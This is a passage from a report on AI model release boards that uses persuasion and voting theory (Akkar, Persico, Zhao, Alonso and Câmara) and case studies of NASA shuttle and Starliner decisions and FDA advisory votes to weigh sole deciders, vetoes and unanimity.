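In the examples so far, members already had evidence, and the board had to decide how to combine it. But on many release boards, the team that built the model wants it released and also designs and runs most of the tests. The voting rule then affects which evidence the board sees. Akkar analyses this situation for a committee voting on a public policy and concludes that one particular member should decide alone. The argument is based on incentives, unlike the impossibility theorems, in which a dictator only keeps the group's preferences consistent. Applying it to AI models is again an extension.

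### A test designed to persuade

All members of Akkar's committee start with the same prior probability $p$ that the policy is good. They all want to enact a good policy and block a bad one, but they differ in how bad they think each error is. Outside the committee is a lobbyist who wants the policy enacted whether it is good or bad. On a release board, the product team would play this part. Events then follow in order:

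1. The team designs a test and commits to publishing the result. The test costs it nothing and can be anything from useless to conclusive.
2. Everyone sees the result and updates by Bayes' rule.
3. Each member can investigate further, privately and at her own expense. More informative investigations cost more.
4. The members vote simultaneously, and a fixed rule turns their votes into a decision. It can be a k-of-n rule, a weighted vote, a set of vetoes or even a lottery whose odds depend on the votes.

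Akkar shows that a sole decider has two thresholds of persuasion. If the test result leaves her belief below the lower one, she blocks the release at once, and if it leaves her belief at or above the upper one, she approves at once. Between them she investigates, much as Pauker and Kassirer's doctor orders another test, and her investigation moves her belief to exactly one of the two thresholds. Her approval threshold, the belief above which she prefers approving to blocking, lies between these two because an investigation is worth doing only if it could change her decision.

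Suppose that Boris from the previous example, whose approval threshold is 0.75, has thresholds of persuasion of 0.55 and 0.95. The prior odds are even, so without a test he blocks the model. If the team runs a fairly weak test that moves his belief to either 0 or 0.75, the good result comes up two thirds of the time. Boris then investigates, and his belief is equally likely to fall to 0.55 or rise to 0.95, so the team gets its release only a third of the time. If the team instead runs a test strong enough to take him straight to 0.95, the good result comes up 53% of the time and he approves without investigating. The team therefore does better by supplying the evidence that Boris would otherwise have gathered himself.

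The team has no reason to raise the decider's confidence that a model is safe above 0.95, since he already approves at that level. It also gains nothing by leaving him in doubt after a bad result. If a bad result left his confidence at 0.2, some of the rejected models would be safe, and the team could test that group again and win approval for part of it. The team's best test therefore passes every safe model, so any model that fails is certainly unsafe.

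Let $t$ be the decider's upper threshold and $f$ the share of unsafe models that pass. After a pass, the probability that the model is safe is $p/(p+(1-p)f)$. The team lets through as many unsafe models as it can while keeping this probability at $t$, which gives

$$f=\frac{p(1-t)}{t(1-p)}.$$

In other words, the false release rate is the prior odds of safety divided by the odds that the decider needs.

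| Decider's upper threshold | Unsafe models released, prior 0.25 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 11% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

A good reputation makes the team's job easier. With an upper threshold of 0.9, one in ten released models is unsafe at any of these priors, but a developer whose models are usually safe gets a larger share of its unsafe ones released. If the prior is 0.9 or higher, the team provides no evidence and the decider releases everything.

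### The most-demanding member

Akkar calls the member with the highest upper threshold the most-demanding member. The upper threshold depends on both a member's approval threshold and how easily they can investigate, because someone who can easily check a claim will do so even when already fairly convinced. The most-demanding member therefore may not be the one with the strictest approval threshold.

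A simple case of Akkar's cost function shows the effect. Suppose the cost of an investigation is a constant $c$ times the average squared change in the member's belief, with that member's loss from a false release as the unit. For a member with approval threshold $h$, the two thresholds of persuasion are then

$$h\pm\frac{1}{4ch},$$

provided that both lie between 0 and 1. Clara has an approval threshold of 0.9, but suppose that she is busy and has no testers of her own, so her $c$ is 14. She investigates only between 0.88 and 0.92. Boris runs a laboratory and has a $c$ of 1.67, which gives the thresholds of 0.55 and 0.95 used above.

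Boris is therefore more demanding than Clara, although he is bolder. If a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before review, the team gets 8.7% of its unsafe models past Clara and 5.3% past Boris. Both approve every safe model. Clara considers releasing an unsafe model nine times as bad as blocking a safe one. By that measure, the average loss is 0.39 if she decides and 0.24 if he does, so she should want him to have the final say.

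Boris never uses his laboratory to investigate in this example, because the team's test always leaves him certain enough to decide without it, but the laboratory is still useful as a threat. If the company closed it for lack of use, his upper threshold would fall to 0.75 and a third of unsafe models would get through.

### Why other voting rules do no better

Akkar's theorem shows that, compared with letting the most demanding member decide alone, no other simultaneous voting rule blocks more bad policies, enacts more good ones, or reduces any member's spending on investigations.

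Half of the proof is already done. When the most-demanding member decides alone, nobody investigates. The other members have no reason to, because their votes have no effect, and the lobbyist's test gives the decider all the certainty she wants. The committee also enacts every good policy. Under another rule, it could do better only by enacting fewer bad policies, and therefore fewer policies overall.

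The other half shows that no rule can do that. Whatever the rule, the lobbyist can run the test he would have run for the most demanding member. A good result raises everyone's belief to her upper threshold, which is at least as high as anyone else's, so each member would approve without investigating if deciding alone. Sharing the decision doesn't give them more reason to investigate, because a sole decider who finds bad news can always stop the policy, while a member of a group may not be able to. So members who expect their colleagues to vote yes without investigating are willing to do the same.

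The lobbyist can thus get at least as many approvals from any committee as from the most demanding member alone. She already approves every good policy, so any extra approvals must go to bad ones. The lobbyist would choose a different test for another committee only if it won him more approvals, and those extra approvals would also go to bad policies.

On any board whose members have all seen the same evidence, giving a veto to the member who is hardest to convince produces the same decisions as letting her decide alone, provided that the others vote yes and leave the matter to her. This argument therefore doesn't decisively favor a sole decider over a veto. In this model, the team produces better evidence because she can block a release. The power to force a release over her colleagues' objections adds nothing, because by the time she wants a release, they do too.

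### How much depends on the assumptions

The lobbyist's free choice of test matters most. Akkar shows that the theorem survives with a limited set of tests if the set includes the one that the lobbyist would have designed for the most demanding member. Without that test, the theorem can fail. In a counterexample with two members, the prior is 0.5, the stricter member's approval threshold is 0.8 and the laxer member's is 0.6. Neither member ever finds investigating worthwhile, so their upper thresholds are also 0.8 and 0.6. The lobbyist has only two tests. One leaves the committee's belief at 0.8 or 0.2, and the other leaves it at 0.6 or 0.

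If the stricter member decides, the lobbyist has to use the first test, because no result from the second can convince her. She then approves 80% of good policies and blocks 80% of bad ones. If the laxer member decides, the lobbyist uses the second test, which produces a favourable result five times in six. All good policies then pass, but only a third of the bad ones are blocked, so neither decider is better on both errors.

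This example is less troubling for a safety board than it looks. The stricter decider still gives the lower average loss unless a false block is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false release. Even the laxer member, who thinks a false release is 1.5 times as bad as a false block, has an average loss of 0.25 when the stricter member decides and 0.50 when deciding alone. The danger is greater if the lobbyist has only the second test, because the stricter member would then block every policy, including the good ones.

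Assuming that the team can choose any test also implies that strictness has no drawback, which is hard to believe. A member who sees no benefit in releasing even a safe AI model, and whose approval threshold is therefore 1, would be the ideal decider in Akkar's model. The team would have to run a conclusive test, and she would release every safe model and no unsafe ones. But no test available to a real board is conclusive, so she would never approve a release.

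A more moderate decider might want to promise to accept only conclusive evidence. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) explains why voters would struggle to keep such a promise. Once a strong but imperfect result arrives, most of them would rather approve than refuse on principle, and a minority could hardly prove in court that the test wasn't informative enough. Alonso and Câmara consider a voting rule easier to enforce. A company could get some of the same benefit by writing a high threshold into its release policy, if its teams can produce evidence strong enough to meet it.

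The commitment to publish is just as important. At even prior odds, passing a test that 11% of unsafe models pass is enough to meet an upper threshold of 0.9. But if the team could secretly run the test five times and publish only a pass, 45% of unsafe models would pass at least once, assuming the runs were independent. The odds that a model with a published pass is safe would then be only about 2.2 to 1. A board needs to know how many times the team ran a test, and it should agree on the method before the team sees any results.

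Differences in prior beliefs can change who is hardest to satisfy. Suppose Boris trusts the developer and starts at odds of 3 to 1 that the model is safe, while Clara starts at even odds. Boris requires final odds of 19 to 1, so evidence of about 6 to 1 is enough for him. Clara requires final odds of only 11.5 to 1, but she needs evidence of 11.5 to 1 to get there, so she is now harder to convince. The team's own prior also affects which test it is willing to offer. A team that is 99% sure its model is safe would expect a lenient test, one that 11% of unsafe models pass, to raise its chance of release by only a tenth of a percentage point compared with a conclusive test. It might therefore offer a very demanding test without pressure.

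Akkar also compares voting rules in the equilibrium that suits the lobbyist best. A sole decider doesn't have to predict what colleagues will do, but committee members do, so a committee can settle into different habits. If members expect their colleagues to keep investigating after a favourable test, they may want their own evidence before deciding whether to support or counteract those colleagues' votes. Such a committee might catch bad policies that a sole decider would let through. Akkar acknowledges that these equilibria may exist but leaves open when they arise and how well they work. A board with a strong culture of independent checking could therefore be an exception to the theorem.

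### When members have to find the evidence themselves

When no lobbyist supplies evidence, the members' own efforts to gather it matter more. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico 2004) studies identical members who gather evidence and then vote. They gather too little because gathering takes effort from one member but benefits them all. The paper finds that requiring a large majority or unanimity can be best only if the evidence available to each member is accurate enough. This holds whatever the members' preferences and however much effort the evidence takes. *Consensus and the Accuracy of Signals* (Persico 2000) reports that it also holds when members differ.

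Accuracy appears to matter because it changes how often one member's vote decides the outcome. Consider a board of five with even prior odds and honest votes. If each member is right 60% of the time, a given member's vote decides the outcome in only 8% of cases under unanimity but in 35% under simple majority. Few people would work hard on the evidence if their vote mattered in only 8% of cases. If each member is right 95% of the time, the figures are 41% under unanimity and 1% under simple majority. Unanimity then gives members more reason to work, because the others usually agree and one mistake can block a safe model.

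Adding members doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Information Acquisition in Committees* (2008), by Gerardi and Yariv, finds that the best committee size does not rise or fall steadily as the members' evidence becomes more accurate.

Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, asks whom to appoint to a committee when members choose how precise their evidence will be and share it before voting. The best committee requires unanimity to overturn the default. One member leans moderately towards the default and casts the decisive vote. All the others are extremely opposed to the default, and they gather the evidence. If a release board holds models by default, its decisive member should lean moderately towards holding, and everyone else should be extremely keen to release.

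The enthusiasts can't outvote the cautious member, so they can get a release only by changing her mind with evidence. They work hard to gather it because more precise evidence is more likely to persuade her. Zhao calls this the incentive to reduce disagreement. If the effort required rises in proportion to the precision of the evidence, one enthusiast gathers all of it and a board of two is enough. If each further gain in precision takes more effort than the last, a larger board divides the work and gathers more evidence.

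The person who appoints this committee does better letting it decide than hearing its evidence and deciding herself. With proportional costs, she should also choose a decisive member who is more attached to the default than she is. She will sometimes disagree with the result, but the enthusiasts' extra evidence more than makes up for that. Zhao judges the committee only by its decisions, whereas Akkar also counts what members spend.

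Enthusiasts might also hide bad results. Zhao shows that full disclosure is still an equilibrium if members can verify each other's evidence and talk before voting. On a release board, the cautious member could vote to hold whenever an enthusiast refuses to show a result, so the enthusiast would gain nothing by hiding it.

### When members cannot investigate

Many boards have no testing capacity. Alonso and Câmara study voters who can only watch a politician's experiment, as a company's directors might rely on a report their chief executive commissioned. A sole decider gains nothing from the experiment, because the politician gives her only enough evidence to make her indifferent between approving and blocking. She may therefore want to hand the decision to someone stricter. If Boris has no laboratory, the team aims for a belief of 0.75 and his average loss is 0.50, the same as if he never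 released anything. If he lets Clara decide and she can't investigate either, the team has to reach 0.9 and his loss falls to 0.17.

A strict voting rule can do the same for a whole board. Suppose five members have approval thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and the prior odds are even. If a release needs three votes, the team has to convince only the member with the 0.8 threshold, and 25% of unsafe models pass. That share falls to 11% if a release needs four votes and 5% if it needs all five. Every safe model passes under all three rules. Alonso and Câmara prove that no voter prefers any other rule to unanimity if the voters agree on which states of the world make a proposal better and would all agree on the decision if they knew the truth.

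This differs from the earlier calculations, in which unanimity blocked most safe models, because the evidence comes from a different source. When five members each have a separate, imperfect signal, one of them will often get a false warning. Here, the team produces a single public result and designs it to satisfy the strictest member, so nobody else has a reason to object.

Majority rule has a further weakness when a release has more than two possible consequences. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, a proposal gives one of three voters a gain of 1.1, while the other two each lose 1. Nobody knows who will gain, and each voter is equally likely to. Without any evidence, each voter expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. The politician then runs an experiment that identifies one of the losers. The other two now each have an even chance of gaining, so they each expect to gain 0.05 and vote yes.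 The same happens whichever loser the experiment identifies, so the proposal always passes.

The voters in this example have conflicting interests, but the problem can also arise among voters who would all agree if they knew the truth. On a release board, a team might use one set of results to persuade the members worried about cyber-attacks and another to persuade those worried about privacy, so that each set secures a different majority. Requiring unanimity prevents this because the team has to convince every member with the same set of results.

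Private briefings make majority rule weaker still. *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) studies a sender who can give each voter a separate signal about a project. When approval must be unanimous and the project is good for all the voters or for none, the result matches the formula for $f$ above, with the strictest voter's approval threshold in place of $t$. If approval doesn't require every vote, a sender who can base each voter's signal on the whole situation can get approval almost every time.

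The trick is easiest to see with two voters when one yes is enough. The sender recommends approval to both voters about 98% of the time if the project is good for both, and about 99% of the time if it is bad for both. Neither vote matters in those cases, because the other voter's yes is enough. Each voter is the only one advised to approve 1% of the time if the project is good for both, and 0.01% of the time if it is bad for both. A voter who considers only the cases in which her yes would matter therefore has 100 to 1 evidence in the project's favour, and she votes yes. As a result, the project passes about 99% of the time even when it is bad for both.

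Bardhi and Guo find that the sender can't guarantee approval if each voter's signal depends only on the part of the project that concerns them. A company that uses majority rule could therefore restrict each private briefing to the member's own area or, better, require the team to show everyone the same evidence. A sole decider avoids the problem because there are no other votes to play off against hers. Akkar argues that the theorem also holds when the lobbyist can communicate privately with each member.

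### The product team as lobbyist

A release board fits this setting in some respects. A product team usually knows its model best, designs many of the evaluations and gains from a release. It may also settle on an evaluation plan before it knows how the finished model will behave. Bardhi and Guo give a similar reason for assuming commitment by research departments, which design their tests before they know the quality of their innovations. Unlike a pure lobbyist, a real team would also suffer if it released a dangerous model. That difference may matter little, since Alonso and Câmara report that their results on voting rules still hold if the politician in their model also prefers better proposals to worse ones.

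Akkar's model is a much worse fit for the test itself. In the model, a lobbyist can produce whatever evidence the decider requires, but a product team may not know how to build a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones, so it could be unable to satisfy a strict decider even if it sincerely wanted to. If a bad model misbehaves only once in a thousand prompts, then by Kaur's formula a clean result on the largest test suite Kaur reviewed would not raise the odds that a model is safe from even to 9 to 1.

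Suppose the best available test is right 80% of the time, so a pass raises the probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.8. Clara investigates only when her belief is between 0.88 and 0.92, so she holds every model. Boris can do better because he has a laboratory and investigates after a pass. In 62.5% of those investigations, his belief rises to 0.95 and he releases the model. Overall, he releases 59% of safe models and 3% of unsafe ones. This makes him a far better decider than Clara, even though the theorem's conclusion about free evidence no longer holds, because each investigation is now about 6% as bad for him as a false release.

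When tests are weak, a company should therefore care more about a decider's ability to investigate than about her caution. She would need her own testers, enough time and access to the model, and the right to commission tests the product team didn't choose. Without these, a strict sole decider can get strong evidence only if the team knows how to supply it.

Akkar's model also assumes that members have no private evidence before the lobbyist acts, but members of a release board may know about earlier failures, weaknesses in a particular test or results from outside researchers. If they can't or won't share this evidence, a sole decider can't use it, whereas a vote can use some of it. The earlier calculations on combining independent signals then apply, and they favour a sole decider only if she is much more accurate than everyone else. The theorem fits best when nearly all the evidence comes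 from the team and everyone sees it.

Finally, someone has to choose the decider. In the model, every member would be content with the most demanding member as decider, but the lobbyist wants the least demanding. Executives who want a release as much as the product team does may choose someone easy to satisfy, or appoint a strict person and give her no way to check the team's claims. A decider outside the company, such as a government, might be harder to satisfy than any employee, but would also need a way to investigate.

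## NASA launch decisions, where many people can say no

Before a launch, the NASA official in charge polls the organisations responsible for the vehicle, and each answers "go" or "no-go". One firm no-go normally stops the countdown, so the poll works much like a unanimity rule. Yet two space shuttle crews died after managers set aside engineers' warnings. Detailed public reports on both accidents let readers follow each warning from person to person.

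### Four levels of approval

In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) described the reviews that preceded a launch. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. NASA's project managers reviewed it at Level III, and the shuttle programme manager reviewed it at Level II. At Level I, the Associate Administrator for Space Flight chaired a final review about two weeks before launch. A Mission Management Team took over for the last 48 hours, and senior officials encouraged people to report new problems until launch.

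This is a series sign-off with four stages. It should make a false release very unlikely if every reviewer sees separate evidence, as in the earlier calculation, but NASA's upper levels relied largely on what the lower levels sent them. If Level III left out a problem, Levels II and I approved the launch on the same incomplete record, so their signatures added almost no protection.

Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, testified that programme rules required critical problems to be reported to him and, through him, to Level I. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters qualified, because since December 1982 NASA had classed them as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. After inspectors found a damaged seal in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a constraint on further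 launches, then waived it six times in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the head of Level I, knew about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy's project also didn't log O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that tracked anomalies from flight to flight.

### The night before Challenger

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the Florida launch site would be far below freezing overnight and about 26°F at launch. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight were at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had blown past some of the seals and left black soot behind them. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, feared that cold, stiff rubber would move into place too slowly to hold the gas back.

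At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol told Marshall's managers that the launch should wait until at least noon. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, suggested alerting Aldrich. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to, and later testified that he hadn't understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay.

A second teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 participants, none of them from Levels I or II. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who ran its booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice, so at that point Thiokol had in effect vetoed the launch.

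Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April if NASA adopted it. Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the discussion lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson again argued for delay, using photographs and a sketch of the joint. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers.

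When Kilminster came back on the line, he recommended launching. Reinartz asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call, but the others told him it wasn't his concern and that they would pass his worries on in an advisory capacity. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings, which Mulloy regarded as a resolved Level III issue. Challenger launched the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

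| Person | Place in the chain | Could stop the launch? | Knew Thiokol had first advised against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | Level IV | Not once their managers took over | Yes |
| Kilminster | Level IV | Yes, by refusing to recommend it | Yes |
| Mulloy and Reinartz | Level III | Yes | Yes |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Outside the chain | Only by raising an objection | In part |
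| Aldrich | Level II | Yes | No |
| Gene Thomas, launch director | Kennedy Space Center | Yes | No |
| Moore | Level I | Yes | No |

Thomas testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the 53°F limit. That is easy to say after an accident, but the Mission Management Team had called off a launch the day before because of crosswinds, so its members were willing to stop one. The Rogers Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

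Thiokol's managers withdrew the company's veto themselves. The commission concluded that they did so at Marshall's urging and "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said Marshall's criticism had made little difference to him. Whichever account is right, a supplier is badly placed to hold a veto over its own customer. An outside testing firm that depends on an AI developer for its next contract would be in a similar position on a release board.

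### Who had to prove what

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim that the boosters were ready. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He noticed the change only several days later.

Shifting the burden of proof to the objectors greatly lowered the threshold for approving a launch. Suppose a review normally allows a launch only if the vehicle is at least 99% likely to be safe. If the objectors must instead show that it is at least 99% likely to be unsafe, the launch goes ahead whenever the probability of safety is above 1%. The formula $L/(L+g)$ gives a threshold of 0.01 only if a needless delay is 99 times as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. Nobody on the call believed that, but nobody had to argue for it either, because the threshold changed when those in favor of launching started asking the objectors for proof.

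Inconclusive evidence favours whichever choice is the default, and Thiokol's evidence was inconclusive. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, though it left less soot. In a laboratory rig, an O-ring had sealed at 30°F. When Marshall's managers asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he said he couldn't. All this was good reason to doubt that the boosters would fail, but it did little to show that they were safe at a temperature well below that of any earlier flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the seals held even on the final flight, so nobody could have proved beforehand that they would all fail.

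The same thing happened with ice on the launch pad. Rocco Petrone, head of the shuttle division at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA knew that Rockwell considered a launch unsafe. At the 9 a.m. meeting on launch day, one of them said that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich heard this as less than an unqualified "go", and NASA's director of shuttle engineering didn't hear a "no-go". Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, remarked that "maybe" isn't an answer in a launch poll. The ice did not cause the accident, but the commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and also faulted NASA for seeming to demand proof that launching was unsafe.

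A poll could avoid this by counting anything short of a clear "go" as a "no-go". On a release board, a member's statement that "I can't assure you it's safe" would then count as a vote to hold, and the chair couldn't treat it as just a comment.

### Columbia and the missing photographs

On 17 January 2003, the day after Columbia's launch, analysts saw on film that a large piece of insulating foam had hit the shuttle's left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), the Mission Management Team was supposed to meet daily but met only five times during the flight. Its chair, Linda Ham, was also due to help manage the launch of the next mission. If she found that the foam was dangerous, NASA's rules would delay that launch until engineers had solved the problem.

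The engineers analysing the strike couldn't tell exactly where the foam had hit, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, asked through his managers, and contractor staff asked by another route. On 22 January two shuttle managers, Wayne Hale and Lambert Austin, contacted the Defense Department without Ham's permission. Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and none said yes, but she didn't ask the engineers analysing the strike. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

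A contractor manager told the team that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the board later asked the engineers what that meant, most of them shrugged. They needed images to find out whether the damage was serious, but they had to show that it might be serious before NASA would seek any. This again reversed the burden of proof, this time for a request for evidence.

Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day another department offered to try to get the images for him. He declined because he expected that the same managers would have to approve the request.

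Ham reportedly said there was no point in looking, since nobody could do anything about any damage they found. A test is useless when no result could change the decision, but Harold Gehman, who chaired the board, said NASA could have launched the shuttle Atlantis to rescue the crew if it had known about the damage early enough, according to CBS News. Nobody at NASA had checked how good the military's images would be, and nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know.

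On 24 January the engineers briefed Don McCormack, who managed the mission's evaluation room. Their software had been validated on debris of up to three cubic inches, and they estimated this piece of foam at 1,200 cubic inches. They stressed the uncertainties but concluded that their analysis didn't show a danger to the flight. An hour later McCormack gave the management team a spoken summary, without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", and Ham restated his conclusion as a need to replace tiles after landing. Nobody asked for minority views, and the official minutes left out the foam strike.

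Three days later an engineering manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they agreed the flight was safe. They all said yes, although most structural engineers still wanted the images. A formal poll would therefore have produced a unanimous "go" for re-entry. Columbia broke up during its descent on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

These engineers needed the power to order more evidence. A veto probably would not have helped them, because they had accepted the conclusion and could not keep a crew in orbit indefinitely. A release board needs the same power if its members can vote against a model but must ask the product team's permission to run another test.

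### An authority outside the programme

The Rogers Commission had recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), NASA created the office without that authority, and each space centre kept a safety organisation that reported to the centre's own director. During Columbia's flight in 2003, the agency's top safety official heard about a possible request for images and deferred to the shuttle's managers. The Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) adds that the programme's safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

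The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical requirements, hold the sole right to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint six times before Challenger or kept the erosion off the list of anomalies.

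NASA now gives engineering, safety and medical specialists lines of authority separate from those of the programmes they oversee. It also has a formal dissent procedure, under which someone who disagrees with an important decision can have both sides put their case to the next level of management and, if necessary, to the head of the agency. The manager who rejected the objection can't block the appeal, so a person in Rocha's position would no longer have to bypass the chain of command to be heard. But someone still has to decide to dissent, and the procedure can do little for people who expect to suffer for it.

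### Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on its first crewed test. Several thrusters failed during the approach. NASA reviewed the flight data, ran ground tests and decided to bring the capsule back empty (CGTN, 2026). It landed in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

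Caution meant giving up much less with Starliner than with Columbia, because a second spacecraft could bring the astronauts home. In the threshold formula, the gain $g$ from using Starliner was small, while the possible loss was as large as ever. A high threshold was therefore easy to justify, although the astronauts spent 286 days in orbit instead of the week or two they had expected.

The capsule's safe landing doesn't show that NASA was too cautious. Suppose its managers thought the chance of a disaster was either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. A safe landing was 99% likely in the first case and 90% in the second, so the landing multiplies the odds in favour of the lower risk by only 1.1.

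NASA published a 311-page investigation of the Starliner mission in February 2026. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that disagreements over how to bring the crew home had "deteriorated into unprofessional conduct" while the astronauts were still in orbit, according to WLRN's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026). In Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026), one unnamed staff member described yelling in meetings, another said that managers filtered out or dismissed input that didn't fit the outcome they wanted, and a third said, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed."

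A few anonymous quotations can't show how common these experiences were, and Isaacman, who took over in December 2025, was judging decisions made before he arrived. Still, the third remark describes a failure that a dissent procedure can't correct, because people who have stopped speaking up raise no objections to pass upward.

The earlier decision to launch looks worse than the decision about the return. Isaacman said that Starliner should not have flown with a crew (Wattles, 2026, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*). According to Aerospace America, the investigators found that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts sometimes overrode technical concerns. NASA's separate technical authorities were in place for both decisions, so their existence alone doesn't explain why only the second went well. The thruster failures probably mattered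 more, because they were hard to dismiss once they had happened.

Isaacman also blamed the more than 30 launch attempts before the flight for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". The simple threshold model leaves out this downside of holding. A release board that blocks an AI model several times may find each further block harder to defend, even if the evidence hasn't improved.

At first, NASA also let the programme that oversaw Starliner investigate itself, which Isaacman called "inconsistent with NASA safety culture". Starliner will fly again, but without astronauts until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

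### How much a few accidents can establish

These cases are weak evidence that a hard veto for engineers would have made flights safer overall, although they make one look attractive. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counts 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last flight and 87 between the two accidents, so NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk of losing the shuttle was the same on every flight, that record is compatible with a risk anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%. If a new decision rule halved the risk from 2% to 1%, NASA would need about 2,300 flights under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standards.

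Accident investigators also see an unusual sample of objections, because they study the warnings that came before a disaster and seldom count those that managers dismissed before a safe flight. All six launches for which Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint ended safely, so anyone judging him by results just before Challenger's launch would have thought him right each time. Accident reports also don't count the launches that cautious people stopped for no good reason. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate how accurate the engineers' objections were or how much weight they deserved.

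The reports are much better evidence of how a warning gets lost, because sworn testimony and e-mails record each step. According to the reports, Aldrich and Moore both had the power to stop the Challenger launch, but nobody told them that Thiokol's engineers wanted it stopped. Changing the voting rule would not have fixed this failure to pass on the warning.

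## Drug approval at the FDA, where advisers vote and one official decides

Unlike the engineers' warnings before Challenger's last flight, objections to a new drug at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually reach the official who decides. They arrive in writing and sometimes through a public vote, but the official can still approve the drug. The agency's record therefore shows how officials respond to advice they dislike.

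### From trial to decision

A company tests its own drug, but federal law requires it to provide substantial evidence from "adequate and well-controlled" trials. Borio (2016) describes this standard in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, a memo about an appeal by Ellis Unger, who ran one of the FDA's review offices. According to Unger's appeal, the standard typically means two studies with p-values below 0.05, so that a useless drug would rarely produce either result.

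This is a demanding test. Suppose a trial succeeds 80% of the time if the drug works and 2.5% of the time if it does nothing (half of the 5%, because the other half covers results that make the drug look harmful). Two independent successes multiply the odds that the drug works by $(0.8/0.025)^2=1{,}024$, the same factor as five "safe" signals on the board of five. One success and one failure multiply the odds by only about 6.6.

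Doctors, statisticians and pharmacologists on the FDA's staff then review the data, and the head of a review office normally signs the decision. The agency can also consult an advisory committee of outside experts, which may include patient, consumer and industry representatives. The law requires these committees to meet in public, with rare exceptions. They usually vote, but the vote isn't binding.

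### How often the agency departs from the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings on drugs and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice in 22% of cases, and in three quarters of those it was more cautious than the committee. It departed more often when the committee was divided, which makes sense if a narrow vote is weaker evidence.

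*When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports 62 cases in which the FDA was more cautious than its advisers and 21 in which it was less cautious. Only eight of the 21 were approvals of new products. In another twelve, the committee wanted safety measures, such as new warnings, that the FDA didn't adopt within a year. The agency was thus stricter than its advisers about letting products onto the market, but often slower to act on dangers in products already on sale.

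Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions eventually matched 88% of the votes they could compare. For new drugs, the direction of the departures depends on when the counting stops:

| Departure from the vote on a new drug | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
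|---|---|---|
| Not approved after a yes vote | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Approved after a no vote | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

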